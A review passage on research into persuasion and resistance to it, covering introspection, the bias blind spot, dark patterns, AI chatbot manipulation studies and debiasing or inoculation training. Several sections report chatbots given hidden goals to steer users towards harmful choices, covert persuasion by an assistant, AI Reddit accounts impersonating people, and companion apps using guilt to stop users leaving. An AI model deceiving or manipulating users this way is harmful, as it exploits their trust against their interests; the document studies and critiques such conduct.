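People also credit influences that seem to have had no effect. In another experiment, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, which made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the scene. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact. Students who saw it only afterwards predicted almost exactly the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups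 drew on a shared theory of what moves readers. If so, people will explain their own choices correctly when the real cause is conspicuous and plausible, but not otherwise.

People also find it hard to judge how strongly something has influenced them. In an unpublished study that Nisbett and Wilson describe, 60 students guessed how participants in three experiments had behaved on average. Some of the students first learned how one participant had behaved. This information had a huge effect on some of their guesses and none on others, but they always reported relying on it moderately.

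People may not even remember that they have changed their minds. Bem and McConnell (1970) had students write essays against their own opinions. Those who felt they had chosen to write the essay shifted towards its position and, when asked what they had thought a week earlier, gave their new opinion. Someone who misremembers her old view in this way will sincerely report that a message did not change her mind.

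Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although they admit that their own predictions were no better than their subjects' explanations. They also concede that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. Because they mostly compared groups, they could not tell whether the students who reported an influence were the ones it had affected. The experiments show that people can be badly wrong about why they chose something, but not how often this happens in everyday life.

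### Thinking that other people are easier to sway

Most people believe persuasion works mainly on others. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this the third-person effect in 1983. One of his examples was a leaflet that Japanese planes dropped on Iwo Jima during the Second World War, urging black American soldiers not to risk their lives for white men. The soldiers' unit withdrew the next day. Davison knew of no evidence that the leaflet affected the soldiers, but their white officers apparently feared it would.

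Moser and Paul reanalysed the studies from two earlier meta-analyses. When a message was undesirable, people rated its effect on others as greater than its effect on themselves by *d* = 0.83 (interval 0.72 to 0.94), a large difference. For desirable messages the gap reversed (*d* = −0.47), though this figure comes from only seven results. Public service advertisements produced a smaller reversal (*d* = −0.16). The reversal suggests that people prefer whichever answer makes them look better. If they rated others as more easily swayed only because they could not see the objections others were making, the gap would be in the same direction for every message.

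The gap alone doesn't show which rating is wrong, since people might exaggerate the effect on others or underestimate the effect on themselves. *The Hidden Impact of Conspiracy Theories* (Douglas and Sutton, 2008) compared both ratings with actual changes in opinion. One group of students read conspiracy theories about the death of Princess Diana, rated how much they and their classmates agreed with them, and estimated how much both had agreed before reading. Another group gave ratings without reading anything. The readers judged their classmates' change of opinion accurately but underestimated their own.

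Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) found the same pattern for biases in general, and called it the bias blind spot. They described eight biases to Stanford students, such as taking credit for successes and blaming circumstances for failures. On average, the students rated themselves as less susceptible than other Americans. Airport travellers gave similar answers when comparing themselves with other travellers. The students did not claim the same advantage for failings such as procrastination, which people easily notice in themselves.

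In a follow-up, people who had rated themselves better than average on various traits read that most people do this, and then had a chance to reconsider. Of this group, 63% said their ratings had been accurate, and another 13% said their ratings had been too modest.

Intelligence does not seem to help people recognize their own biases. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, tested students on classic biases, including anchoring. Those who scored higher on tests of ability and reflective thinking had blind spots at least as large as other students'. Students with smaller blind spots were no better at avoiding the biases themselves, so differences in actual bias do not seem to justify the students' confidence. The study compared students by ability, so it provides little evidence about the effect of years of education.

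Pronin and Kugler (2007) offered an explanation that fits Nisbett and Wilson's results. People judge how biased others are by their behaviour, but judge themselves by searching their own thoughts for signs of bias. Since bias usually leaves no such signs, they conclude that they are unbiased. In Pronin and Kugler's experiments, people stopped claiming to be less biased than others only after learning how much judgement happens outside awareness.

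### Showing people that they have been fooled

Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002), in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, tested whether this confidence gets in the way of learning to resist. They taught students to judge appeals to authority in advertisements. An appeal was legitimate if the person shown was a real expert on the subject, and illegitimate if, say, a model was only dressed as one. After the lesson, students found advertisements with illegitimate authorities less persuasive and those with legitimate authorities more persuasive.

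In a second experiment, the students applied the lesson to advertisements they had not seen before. The effect also lasted beyond the session and appeared outside the laboratory.

The third experiment dealt with the students' belief that they were hard to fool. Some read only that people like them were vulnerable to such tricks. Others first rated how convincing they found an advertisement with an illegitimate authority, then read that if they had rated it even somewhat convincing, they had been fooled. This version of the lesson produced the most resistance.

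The students' own ratings gave them evidence of their mistakes that introspection could not. Wilson and Brekke's first condition for correcting a bias is knowing that it has occurred, and readers of a general statement about human weakness can assume it applies to someone else. The result seems to conflict with Wood and Quinn's advice not to dwell on people's gullibility, but Sagarin and colleagues gave their students a rule to apply, so admitting a mistake did not leave them helpless. However, their method also strongly hinted at how to rate the next advertisement, and they measured opinions of advertisements rather than purchases.

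### Recognising a manipulative design

Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues (2021), in *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, surveyed 406 British adults about dark patterns. The sample resembled the population in age, gender and ethnicity. On a scale from −2 to 2, participants mostly agreed that website design influences their own choices (1.05), and slightly more strongly that it influences other people's (1.30). The gap was much wider for worry, as participants were somewhat worried for other people (0.60) but on balance not for themselves (−0.29). One wrote, "I know myself well enough to question things and not get manipulated."

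The participants then spent 10 to 40 seconds looking at each of ten redesigned screens from real services, nine of which contained dark patterns. They had to describe anything that might influence them and what the company wanted from it. About 59% correctly identified the pattern on at least five of the nine screens. After reading an explanation of each design, they rated how likely it was to influence them.

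| Design | Fully identified it | Expected influence on themselves (−2 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hotel page warning that only two rooms are left | 84% | 0.39 |
| Refusal button reading "No thanks, I like wearing lame clothes" | 71% | −0.85 |
| Next episode that plays by itself | 49% | 0.72 |
| One button to accept both the terms and tracking cookies | 14% | 0.36 |

People who spotted more of the patterns expected slightly less influence. Their total ratings were 0.58 points lower for each additional pattern, on a scale from −18 to 18, so someone who spotted all nine would expect about five points less influence than someone who spotted none. General awareness that websites influence people made little difference. Better-educated participants spotted more patterns than those who had stopped at high school, but did not expect significantly less influence.

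People who expect a design to influence them are not always failing to resist it. Participants rated autoplay the most influential design but also the most acceptable, presumably because many wanted to see the next episode. Recognising the pattern in the cookie button is of little use to someone who needs the service, because she must accept to get in. The hotel warning comes closest to a failure of awareness, because most people saw what it was for and still leaned towards thinking it would affect them. These ratings are forecasts, though, and people who misjudge past influences may misjudge future ones too. The researchers had also told participants to look for manipulation, so people probably notice less when they are booking a room.

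### Rating a manipulative adviser as helpful

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, compared what people noticed with how much a chatbot had influenced them. They randomly assigned 233 adults, recruited in Chinese and English, to one of three versions of GPT-4o. The neutral version was instructed to help the user. The manipulative version had a hidden goal of steering the user towards a particular harmful option. Its instructions awarded it 100 points for success, 50 for steering the user to another harmful option and none if the user chose the best one. The third version had the same goal and a list of tactics, including flattery, false urgency and guilt. All three had the participant's scores on a short personality test.

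Each participant considered three imaginary situations, either financial or emotional. The financial ones were choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine or an online clothes shop. The best option met the user's needs within budget. The others were a suspiciously cheap product that did not exist, one that cost too much and had unnecessary features, and one with a low initial price but a costly subscription. The emotional situations concerned low self-esteem, a quarrel with a close friend and criticism at work. The best response was to deal with the problem actively, and the others were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself.

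Participants rated every option from 1 to 10, talked to the chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. In the table, shifts are shares of all choices (three per person), and the last two columns are shares of people.

| Situation and chatbot | Shifted to a harmful option | Shifted to the best option | Called the chatbot helpful | Mentioned signs of influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
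| Financial, neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Financial, hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Financial, hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional, neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| Emotional, hidden goal | 42.3% | 11.7% | 86.5% | 8.1% |
| Emotional, hidden goal and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% | 75.6% | 9.8% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures for the neutral chatbot (35.8%) and the one with only a hidden goal (62.3%). The table uses the figures from the detailed results.

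About 82% of the 154 people who used either of the two manipulative versions called the chatbot helpful, compared with 92% of those who used the neutral one. Only 23 of the 154 (15%) mentioned signs of influence. The list of tactics made the chatbot no more effective, though more people seemed to notice something in the financial situations.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that most participants were unaware of the manipulation. That is probably right, but more people may have noticed than the 15% who mentioned an influence, because the researchers counted remarks in open comments and never asked directly whether the chatbot had an ulterior motive. The book-shopping experiment did ask about steering, and most of its participants noticed nothing either. Only 23 people in Sabour and colleagues' experiment mentioned an influence, which is too few to show whether noticing it protected them.

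People's descriptions of themselves also did little to predict who would resist. Before the experiment, participants answered questions about traits such as obedience, trust and reactance. Only one of the 12 associations between these traits and harmful or beneficial shifts was statistically significant. Neither participants' confidence in their first choice nor their familiarity with the topic predicted resistance, although a sample of this size could easily miss a modest relationship.

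The count of harmful shifts includes people who moved from one harmful option to another, so it overstates how often a good choice turned into a bad one. A clearer measure is how people rated the option the manipulative chatbot promoted. In the financial situations, this rating rose from 5.54 to 7.04 when the chatbot had only a hidden goal, and from 5.53 to 5.74 with the neutral chatbot. Nobody spent real money, and people may take more care when they do.

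### Resisting most messages without noticing the rest

The psychologist Hugo Mercier thinks people worry too much about gullibility. In *How Gullible Are We?* (2017) and the book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people check a message against what they already know, weigh its arguments, and consider whether its source is competent and well-meaning. In his view, most propaganda and advertising fails, and people lose more by ignoring good information than by believing bad information. For example, when people learn someone else's estimate of a quantity, they typically move only about a third of the way towards it, although moving halfway would usually make them more accurate.

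Some evidence also counts against Gilbert's claim that people automatically believe what they understand. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009) found that people who knew a subject well could reject false statements about it even when distracted. The students Petty and colleagues tested likewise gave more weight to strong arguments than to weak ones.

This is compatible with the surveys, because being hard to persuade is a different ability from knowing when one has been persuaded. Suppose Marta sees 100 advertisements in a week and 98 leave her unmoved. Her belief that advertising doesn't work on her is nearly right, but she may not know which two did work, and one of those may be enough for the lender.

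The checks Mercier describes also work better on some messages than on others. If Marta compares a claim with what she already believes, she will doubt a message that contradicts her beliefs, but not one that opens with her own complaint about the banks. A preselected insurance box contains no claim for her to check.

Participants in Sabour and colleagues' study also had almost nothing to check the chatbot's advice against. The chatbot presented itself as an assistant and hid its goal, and the products had no brand names they might have recognized. It was therefore reasonable to take advice from a source that seemed competent, and doing so helped people when the chatbot was neutral. Mercier's account explains why participants trusted the manipulative version too, and why telling them its goal might have helped.

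His account doesn't explain as well why people believe false claims that look like good evidence, such as the inaccurate ones in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations. People who discount weak arguments can still accept an invented statistic, because it looks as strong as a real one to anyone who can't check it.

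## Field experiments and studies of systems in use

Participants in Sabour and colleagues' experiment had to talk to the chatbot for at least ten turns about a problem the researchers had chosen. In ordinary life, people can ignore a message, leave the conversation or never raise the subject. Field studies show how much influence remains when people are free to do so, and which tactics companies use on people who never volunteered for an experiment.

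### Eight weeks of arguments in passing

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose assistant with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. During the first four weeks, users earned money for tasks such as planning a trip, to get used to the assistant before the main experiment. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. In the third week, the researchers also ran a smaller test. They paid users to discuss social media with the assistant, and gave some of them a version with a hidden instruction to present social media favourably.

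The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 users into groups for eight weeks. For 1,422 of them, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. It was to do so in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation touched on subjects like jobs, money or poverty. The other users had the assistant without this instruction, and at the end 632 of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

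After five weeks, only a third of the targeted users had encountered the hidden argument. The researchers then put an economic news story and some suggested economic topics on everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end of the study. Even so, the assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the targeted users' conversations.

| What the chatbot did | Change in opinion (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
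| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight weeks of hidden arguments, averaged over all targeted users | 0.034 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| The same, estimated for users who actually received the arguments | 0.068 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| Hidden one-sided instruction, with users paid to discuss the topic (social media) | 0.17 | 0.10 to 0.24 |
| One open argument about basic income | 0.36 | 0.31 to 0.41 |

On a question about payments of $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments moved support by about 1 percentage point, which could be chance, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

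Part of this gap arose because the hidden arguments did not reach everyone. Judging by the second row, they would have had about twice the effect if they had, but that is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The arguments that did reach users were also shorter. The sentences that mentioned basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Many were days or weeks old when the researchers asked for people's opinions, whereas the open chat had just ended. Among users whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the previous 24 hours, the effect was 0.099. This hints that the effect faded quickly, though these users may have differed from the rest in other ways.

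Vigilance seems to have mattered less. Users who received the hidden arguments were only slightly more likely to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them (0.13 points higher on a five-point scale), and they trusted it as much as other users did. People in the open conversation recognised the attempt far more often, yet their views moved ten times as far. So a sustained argument about one subject made persuasion strong, and hiding the aim did not make up for the lack of one. Secrecy may still add something when the conversation is otherwise the same, since disclosure halved the effect of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot. But halving the open conversation's effect, from 0.36 to 0.18, would still leave it about five times as large as that of the hidden arguments.

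Even with this cautious approach, targeted users were a little less willing to recommend the assistant, by 0.13 points, or to keep using it, by 0.14 points.

The trial could overstate or understate how persuasive such systems are in ordinary use. The researchers chose an issue on which many Americans have no firm opinion, and paid users $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. Both choices probably made persuasion easier than usual. But the consent form mentioned that people might see persuasive material, which may have made them more guarded, and a company could train a model to persuade or tell it to push harder. Fewer than one in a thousand of the voters invited by email enrolled. The researchers also cancelled a planned follow-up survey because the effect was so small, so nobody knows how long either kind of persuasion lasted.

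The result may also apply less to selling than to politics. Only about 0.7% of conversations on the platform concerned the 2026 midterm elections, so a chatbot with a political aim has to wait for a relevant conversation. Someone who asks a chatbot which loan to take has already started a conversation relevant to a seller, as had the shoppers who asked a chatbot for a book. Instructing that chatbot to persuade roughly doubled the share of shoppers who chose a sponsored title.

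### Undisclosed accounts on Reddit

Unlike Velez and colleagues, the University of Zurich team that posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView did not ask its participants for consent, and argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. They told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the users in April.

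The critics' main objection was the lack of consent. The bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons, in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), that study participants have to know about the risks even when those are low. The experiment also broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and, in a moderator's view, Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots and, if they didn't, whether the forum could serve its purpose. A loss of trust would harm the whole community, including members who never read one of the comments.

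The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the project produced important insights at minimal risk. A spokesperson told 404 Media that the university's ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its decisions were not legally binding (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

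Other researchers have only the text of the comments to study. Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model search them for eight kinds of biased reasoning. The most common were the availability heuristic, which is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind (43.8% of comments), and the representativeness heuristic, which is judging how likely something is by how well it fits a typical case (40.5%). The model also found that 40.4% of comments replaced a hard question with an easier one. One comment defended ordinary voters by claiming that its author had met construction workers who explained social issues better than most political analysts. Confirmation bias, which the paper's abstract lists first, ranked fifth at 24.4%.

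These labels describe faults in the comments' reasoning, not the exploitation of a known weakness in the reader. A comment counted as showing confirmation bias if it dismissed evidence against its own claim, whether or not it appealed to the reader's existing beliefs. In fact, 93.3% of the comments disagreed with or corrected the user at some point, and 72.6% also conceded something. Opening with a concession may make a reader less defensive, which was the purpose of the line about banks in Marta's advertisement, but fair-minded human debaters also concede points.

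Two people checked 400 of the bias labels and mostly agreed with the model. But they had used the same 400 comments to improve its instructions, so its accuracy on the rest was probably lower. Jaidka and Ahmed also found that the comments claimed authority far more often than human comments on the forum, but their human figures came from earlier studies, not from the same discussions. They did not test whether any tactic changed minds. Users reportedly awarded each account 6 to 12 deltas, but that is a poor guide to what such comments would achieve outside a forum devoted to changing minds.

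### Dark patterns on websites and apps

Persuasive designs on screens are easier to study than conversations, because researchers can copy them and regulators can inspect them. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered American survey participants an identity-theft protection plan and led them to believe that their own money was at stake. A control group could simply accept or decline. A mild version marked acceptance as the recommended choice and hid the refusal behind "other options". An aggressive version also made people who tried to refuse sit through more screens. The researchers charged nobody and explained the deception at the end.

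Slides that Strahilevitz (2022) presented to California's privacy regulator give acceptance rates of 11% in the control group, 26% with the mild design and 42% with the aggressive one. If people who abandoned the survey count as refusing, the last two rates fall to 25% and 37%. The drop from 42% to 37% implies that roughly one person in eight left when faced with the aggressive design, while hardly anyone left because of the mild one. A company that wants to keep its customers may therefore do better with the mild design.

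A later experiment tested whether people can resist such designs when they try. University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes how Strahilevitz, Matthew Kugler and two computer scientists built a convincing imitation of a video-streaming service, with real film titles, and had more than 1,700 people sign up. Each person made six privacy choices. Some saw dark patterns, such as a less private option selected in advance, extra clicks for anyone who refused, or repeated requests to reconsider. The researchers told half the participants to protect their privacy as much as possible, and the rest chose as they normally would.

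*Designed to Deceive*, from the University of Chicago Department of Computer Science, reports that the instruction gave some protection, but the dark patterns still led many people to give up data. In terms of Wilson and Brekke's conditions, these participants wanted to resist, but nobody had explained the tactics to them. An explanation might have helped with a preselected option, which a careful person can change once she thinks of it. It would help less with extra clicks or repeated requests, because they make refusal tiresome even for someone who understands what the company is doing.

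Such designs are common. In early 2024, ICPEN (2024), a network of consumer protection authorities, examined 642 sellers' websites and apps and found at least one dark pattern on 75.7% of them and two or more on 66.8%. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *FTC and Consumer Protection Networks Review Use of Dark Patterns* reports that regulators in a parallel check of privacy choices found at least one on about 97% of the websites and apps they reviewed. The consumer check's figures can't be used to measure growth since Mathur and colleagues found dark patterns on 11% of shopping sites five years earlier, because the two studies used different methods and samples. Mathur and colleagues' software counted only certain patterns visible in text, while the 2024 consumer check had people looking at subscription services, where companies have an obvious reason to make cancelling hard.

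These counts don't measure how many customers a design has misled. Court cases sometimes give an idea of the scale. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon, alleging that it had deceptively enrolled millions of people in its Prime subscription and deliberately made it hard to cancel. Amazon settled for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds.

### Companion apps that discourage leaving

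Chatbots can create the same kind of obstacle with words. Many people end a chat by saying goodbye, which signals that they are about to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six apps that offer artificial friends or partners respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app.

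In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used guilt, curiosity, pressure or similar tactics to keep the user talking. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation, used none of these tactics, so a companion does not have to behave this way. The audit can't show that the companies planned the tactics. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character's writer may have made it possessive on purpose.

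To test whether these replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with their own companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and read one of six replies taken from or modelled on the audit. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read such an exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

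| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed (seconds) | Messages sent | Inclined to stop using the app |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say before the user goes | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains that the user gave no answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
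| Begs, saying it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

The paper's headline result is that these replies increased engagement up to 14-fold. That ratio is large mainly because people who received a neutral reply wrote almost nothing more. The most effective reply kept people for about 80 extra seconds. A real companion could use such replies every evening, but the experiment did not test whether they would keep working.

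Staying longer also doesn't mean that the reply had persuaded someone. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply, and found that 75.4% of them repeated that they were leaving. Some were annoyed, but many were being polite. After the chatbot pretended to grab one user by the arm, the user offered to come back after eight that evening. These people knew what they wanted and could see that the chatbot was trying to stop them. They stayed a little longer because ordinary manners make it hard to walk away from someone who is still talking, even a program.

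The hook that withheld information worked differently. Everyone who replied to it showed curiosity, and it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it did not depend on a bond with the companion. People who read it rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they were no more inclined to give up the app or complain about it. This hook kept people longest and was among the tactics that did the company the least harm, so a company has reason to prefer it over the cruder ones.

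### Reaching people at a weak moment

Most of these designs treat every user alike, but a sender who tailors messages could also look for people who are ill, frightened or unhappy. In 2017 The Australian reported on a leaked Facebook document which told an advertiser that the company could tell when teenagers felt insecure, worthless or in need of a confidence boost. Facebook replied that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state, that the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had used it to target advertisements. The report shows that Facebook had studied the idea and described it to an advertiser, but not that any teenager received an advertisement because she was unhappy. According to Swissinfo, Facebook had already drawn criticism in 2014 for secretly altering users' news feeds to see how their friends' posts affected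 their moods, and it later admitted that it had gone about the study in the wrong way.

A sender can often tailor a message without a psychological profile, because people type their troubles into a search box. An advertiser can pay for its link to appear when someone searches for a particular phrase, and a phrase such as "stage four cancer treatment options" reveals both an illness and some desperation. Zenone and colleagues (2024) examined this kind of advertising by clinics that sell unproven cancer treatments. A patient may recognize the link as an advertisement, but to protect herself she would also have to know that the treatment lacks evidence. A "Sponsored" label doesn't give her that medical knowledge, and she has strong reasons to hope the treatment works.

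It is less clear whether some groups are more easily swayed in general. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that less educated people were more susceptible to dark patterns, but in the streaming experiment the designs affected people across income, age and education levels. If susceptibility depends more on circumstances than on the person, protecting only groups considered vulnerable would miss people like Marta, a competent tradeswoman with a broken van and a deadline.

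### Hard to find or hard to see

Little AI persuasion has turned up outside experiments, which supports doubts that it is a large problem. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that making an AI system persuasive is easier than winning people's attention, and that shifting an opinion they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that an AI conversation costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, against $100 for traditional methods. The saving is far smaller than the near-zero cost of generating text would suggest. The trial by Velez and colleagues supports his argument, since their assistant had users' attention for eight weeks and still rarely had a chance to persuade them.

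The opposite argument is that successful covert influence would leave few traces. Researchers posted AI comments for four months on a forum that had active moderators and a rule against such comments, and the forum found out because the researchers disclosed it. Clumsy attempts are much easier to spot. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball, and people noticed quickly. If observers catch mainly the clumsy attempts, the known cases will make AI persuasion look less competent than it is.

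Small effects are also hard to detect, even for someone who knows where to look. Velez and colleagues knew who had received the hidden arguments, had asked about their opinions beforehand and surveyed 2,566 people at the end, but their estimate was still barely distinguishable from zero. A pollster without those advantages could not have found the effect. The study's assistant also argued for basic income with its opponents and against it with its supporters, so shifts in the two groups would partly cancel out in a national average. A company that tried to move everyone in one direction would be easier to catch.

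These points show only that covert persuasion could exist undetected, and they apply mainly to small effects. If ordinary chatbot use moved opinions on a policy by 21 points, as the open conversation did, the shift would be hard to miss. A one-point effect could go unnoticed and still matter in a close election.

Velez and colleagues note that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could look for it by sending the same questions repeatedly and watching for changes in the answers. That would work well for detecting a change that affects every user. To catch an assistant that tailors its arguments, auditors would need test accounts with different histories and opinions, used long enough to give the assistant something to tailor to. They would also need to ask about jobs, money and everyday problems as well as politics, because that is where the hidden arguments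 in this trial appeared.

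## Trials of training: debiasing, inoculation and self-knowledge

By the time an auditor catches a chatbot manipulating people, it has usually talked to many of them. Training is meant to prepare people beforehand, including for messages no auditor will ever see.

Trials of training measure different outcomes that are easy to confuse. Some test whether people can spot a tactic, some test whether they judge correctly (for example, by telling a true claim from a false one), and some test whether they act differently (for example, by leaving a link unopened). Marta could learn to recognise a false countdown and still think the loan is cheap. Or she could see that it is expensive and take it anyway because she needs the van on Monday.

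### Arguing against your own first answer

Debiasing is any training or procedure meant to reduce a bias in judgement. One of the simplest methods comes from *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), which proposes that several biases arise because people fail to think of possibilities that conflict with their beliefs. In one experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder. The researchers asked some of them to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to consider at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. The second instruction reduced bias more. This makes sense if most people already think they are being fair, since the first instruction then gives them no reason to change how they judge the studies.

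Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer applied the idea to anchoring in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000). On their account, a number affects judgement by bringing to mind facts that fit it, so a high price makes people think of reasons why something might be worth that much. When they asked car experts to list arguments against a suggested price for a used car, the price had less effect on the experts' own valuations. In a second study, the effects of the number and the arguments added together. A short or weak list will therefore not fully offset a strong anchor.

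Suppose Marta reads "Others pay £90 a week. You pay £59" and asks herself why £90 might be the wrong figure to compare with. She writes down that the lender chose it, that the advertisement doesn't specify who pays it, and that a weekly price means little without the number of weeks. She then checks the small print and finds 52 payments, or £3,068 for a £2,000 loan. She remembers that a friend paid a credit union £240 to borrow the same amount for a year, and £59 a week no longer looks cheap. She never had to work out how far the £90 had moved her, a task Wilson and colleagues thought people could not do.

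She did need to know something about loans. Asking people for too many reasons can also backfire. In 2002 Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found that asking people for ten ways an event could have turned out differently increased hindsight bias, the feeling that one knew the outcome all along. Apparently, people struggled to think of ten and concluded that there were few.

### Games that teach people about their biases

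Considering the opposite helps only if people remember to do it. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested whether a single training session could make such habits last. Participants either watched an instructional video or played a computer game that gave them practice and feedback on their mistakes. The games reduced bias scores by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced them by at least 19% at both points. These are large effects for one session, but participants knew they were answering test questions, and the questions resembled those in the training.

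Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether the training had an effect when people weren't reminded of it. Business students in Paris played one of the games, in which they search for a missing neighbour. After each episode, experts explain the biases, and players see how biased their own choices were. One type of exercise describes a cake made with honey, margarine and brown flour that turned out well. Players learn to test whether the honey mattered by replacing only the honey, instead of baking another cake with honey.

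In a separate class, the students received a case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, in which a racing team had to decide whether to compete in cold weather. The rewards favoured racing, but the engine was almost certain to fail at that temperature. Students could see this only by comparing a graph of past failures with a second graph of races without failures. Nobody told them that the case was related to the game.

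Of the 108 students who had not yet played, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. That is a relative reduction of 19%, although some copies of the paper give 29% in the abstract. Trained students also rated themselves as less immune to bias than untrained students did (*d* = 0.50).

The main weakness is that students chose their own training dates, so more careful students may have signed up earlier. The trained group scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking. Adjusting for this did not remove the effect, and the effect was at least as large among the 94 students who trained within three days before or after the case (48.0% against 72.7%). Self-selection is therefore a less likely explanation, but only random assignment could rule it out.

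The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Sellier and colleagues compared 57 students who had trained at least 43 days before the case with 125 who had trained within 11 days of it. Most students in both groups still made the wrong choice, which was to race (63.2% and 56.8%), and the difference between the groups was not significant. But the 57 worked on the case after all the training sessions had ended, so the only untrained students in their classes were people who had missed their session. A 2021 review by Korteling and colleagues found only 12 adequate studies of this kind of training that followed people for at least two weeks, and only one that tested whether the training carried over to a different setting.

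### Inoculation against misleading tactics

Debiasing training teaches people about their own errors, while inoculation exposes them to a weakened form of a persuader's misleading tactic, along with a rebuttal, so that they resist it later. William McGuire developed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. He worked with beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the value of brushing your teeth after every meal, because people who have never heard an objection have had no practice in answering one. Reading mild objections with rebuttals protected these beliefs against a later attack better than reading supporting arguments did.

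*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) describes two steps, in which people first realise that their position is open to attack and then go through the rebuttal. For Marta, the first step might be a message that lenders will try to hurry her. The second could be a harmless sample page with a countdown and a suggestion to reload it, so that she sees the clock restart.

Banas and Rains pooled 54 tests in 2010 and found that inoculation worked better than supportive messages or no treatment. It also protected people against arguments the treatment had not mentioned. But messages that made people feel more threatened did not work better, which casts some doubt on McGuire's explanation.

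Most recent work teaches people to recognise tactics that appear in many messages, such as emotional language or a false choice between two options. In 2022 Roozenbeek and colleagues placed 90-second videos about such tactics in YouTube's advertising slots. According to Komissarov, the campaign reached about 5.4 million users at about $0.05 per view. Within a day, some of the viewers and a control group who had not seen a video answered one question asking them to identify the tactic in a short text. Viewers did better by about five percentage points on average. This is a modest gain at a very low price, but the question tested only whether people could spot the tactic soon afterwards.

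In 2024, Pennycook and colleagues tested whether spotting a tactic also helps people judge what is true. In five studies with 7,286 participants, they used headlines based on actual news, some true and some false, and varied whether the wording was emotionally manipulative. People who had watched an inoculation video got better at identifying emotional manipulation but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Both true and false stories can be written manipulatively or calmly, so the skill was of limited use for this task. Combining the video with a prompt that drew attention to accuracy did improve people's judgement, mainly by making them believe more of the true headlines.

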